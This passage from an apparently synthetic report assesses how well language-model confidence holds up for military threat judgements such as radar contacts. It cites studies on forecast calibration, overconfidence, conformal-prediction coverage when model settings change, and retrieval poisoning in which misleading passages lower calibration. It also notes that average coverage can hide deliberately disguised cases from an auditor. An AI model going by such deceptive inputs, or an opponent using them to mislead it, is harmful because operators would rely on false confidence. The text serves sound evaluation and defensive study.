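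Models add much less without searching. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models about 3,000 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. On the later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores 0.024 to 0.033 better than stating the base rate. The models also tended to make large errors on the same events, with an average correlation of 0.62 between their squared errors. Their similar cautious forecasts explain part of this correlation, but a second model's agreement would still be weak confirmation. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best language model alone had a Brier score of 0.095 on 4,974 questions, worse than the 0.076 of a recalibrated outside forecast. Combining language models with that forecast lowered the score slightly, to 0.073.

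Several tests have found that language models are overconfident, whereas the Canadian analysts were underconfident. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found this especially for events to which models assigned high probabilities. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports that five models were wrong on 15% to 32% of the answers they gave with more than 90% confidence.

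Nel's calibration errors are less trustworthy, because different models seem to have used the number to mean different things. The prompt called for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once, yet 65% of its answers were right on questions where the outcome was "yes" only 40% of the time. It must often have answered "no" and given its confidence in "no". On a screen that reads "Hostile: no, 95%", the 95% could likewise be the probability that the contact is hostile or the probability that it is not.

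### Changed settings and false messages

A conformal threshold depends on new cases coming from the same source as the held-out ones, and the model's settings are part of that source. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the trained models and the questions the same but changed settings such as temperature and numerical precision. The method's set of possible answers was meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Across eight small models, it did so 90.2% of the time on average when the settings matched those used to compute the threshold, and 63.9% when they didn't. The worst result was 50.8%. A staff could easily create such a mismatch by computing the threshold on a large computer and then running a compressed copy of the model in the field.

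A change in the mix of cases can do less damage. On a language task in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), standard conformal prediction stayed close to its target on average, but its results varied more than those of a method that adapts to the mix.

Average coverage is a poor safeguard against deception. If an opponent disguises 1% of tracks and the method fails on all of them, 90% coverage on the other tracks still gives 89.1% overall, so an auditor would see almost no change.

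False messages can also leave a model's stated confidence unchanged. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models one passage that supported the right answer and two that supported a wrong one. Average confidence was about the same as with the right passage alone, but ECE rose and AUROC fell. Adding irrelevant passages raised the models' confidence. The researchers had another model write the misleading passages and did not tailor them to a particular system, so a determined opponent might do more harm.

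Missing information can also worsen calibration. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models were very well calibrated when at least one document supported the right answer, and less so when none did. Adding more unhelpful documents to a single helpful one made no significant difference, so the harm from irrelevant text seems to depend on the models and the test.

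Liu and colleagues improved calibration by training models to follow a few rules. Under one rule, a model answers from its own knowledge when the passages contradict each other, as if it had found nothing. That rule suits trivia questions, but a model's training data contains nothing about an aircraft that appeared on radar ten minutes ago. Repeated sampling wouldn't help much, because every answer could repeat the same false message. A separate program could compare the sources and flag contradictions, as Farrell's method does. It might catch a message that conflicts with the radar, but not a deception that fools every source in the same way.
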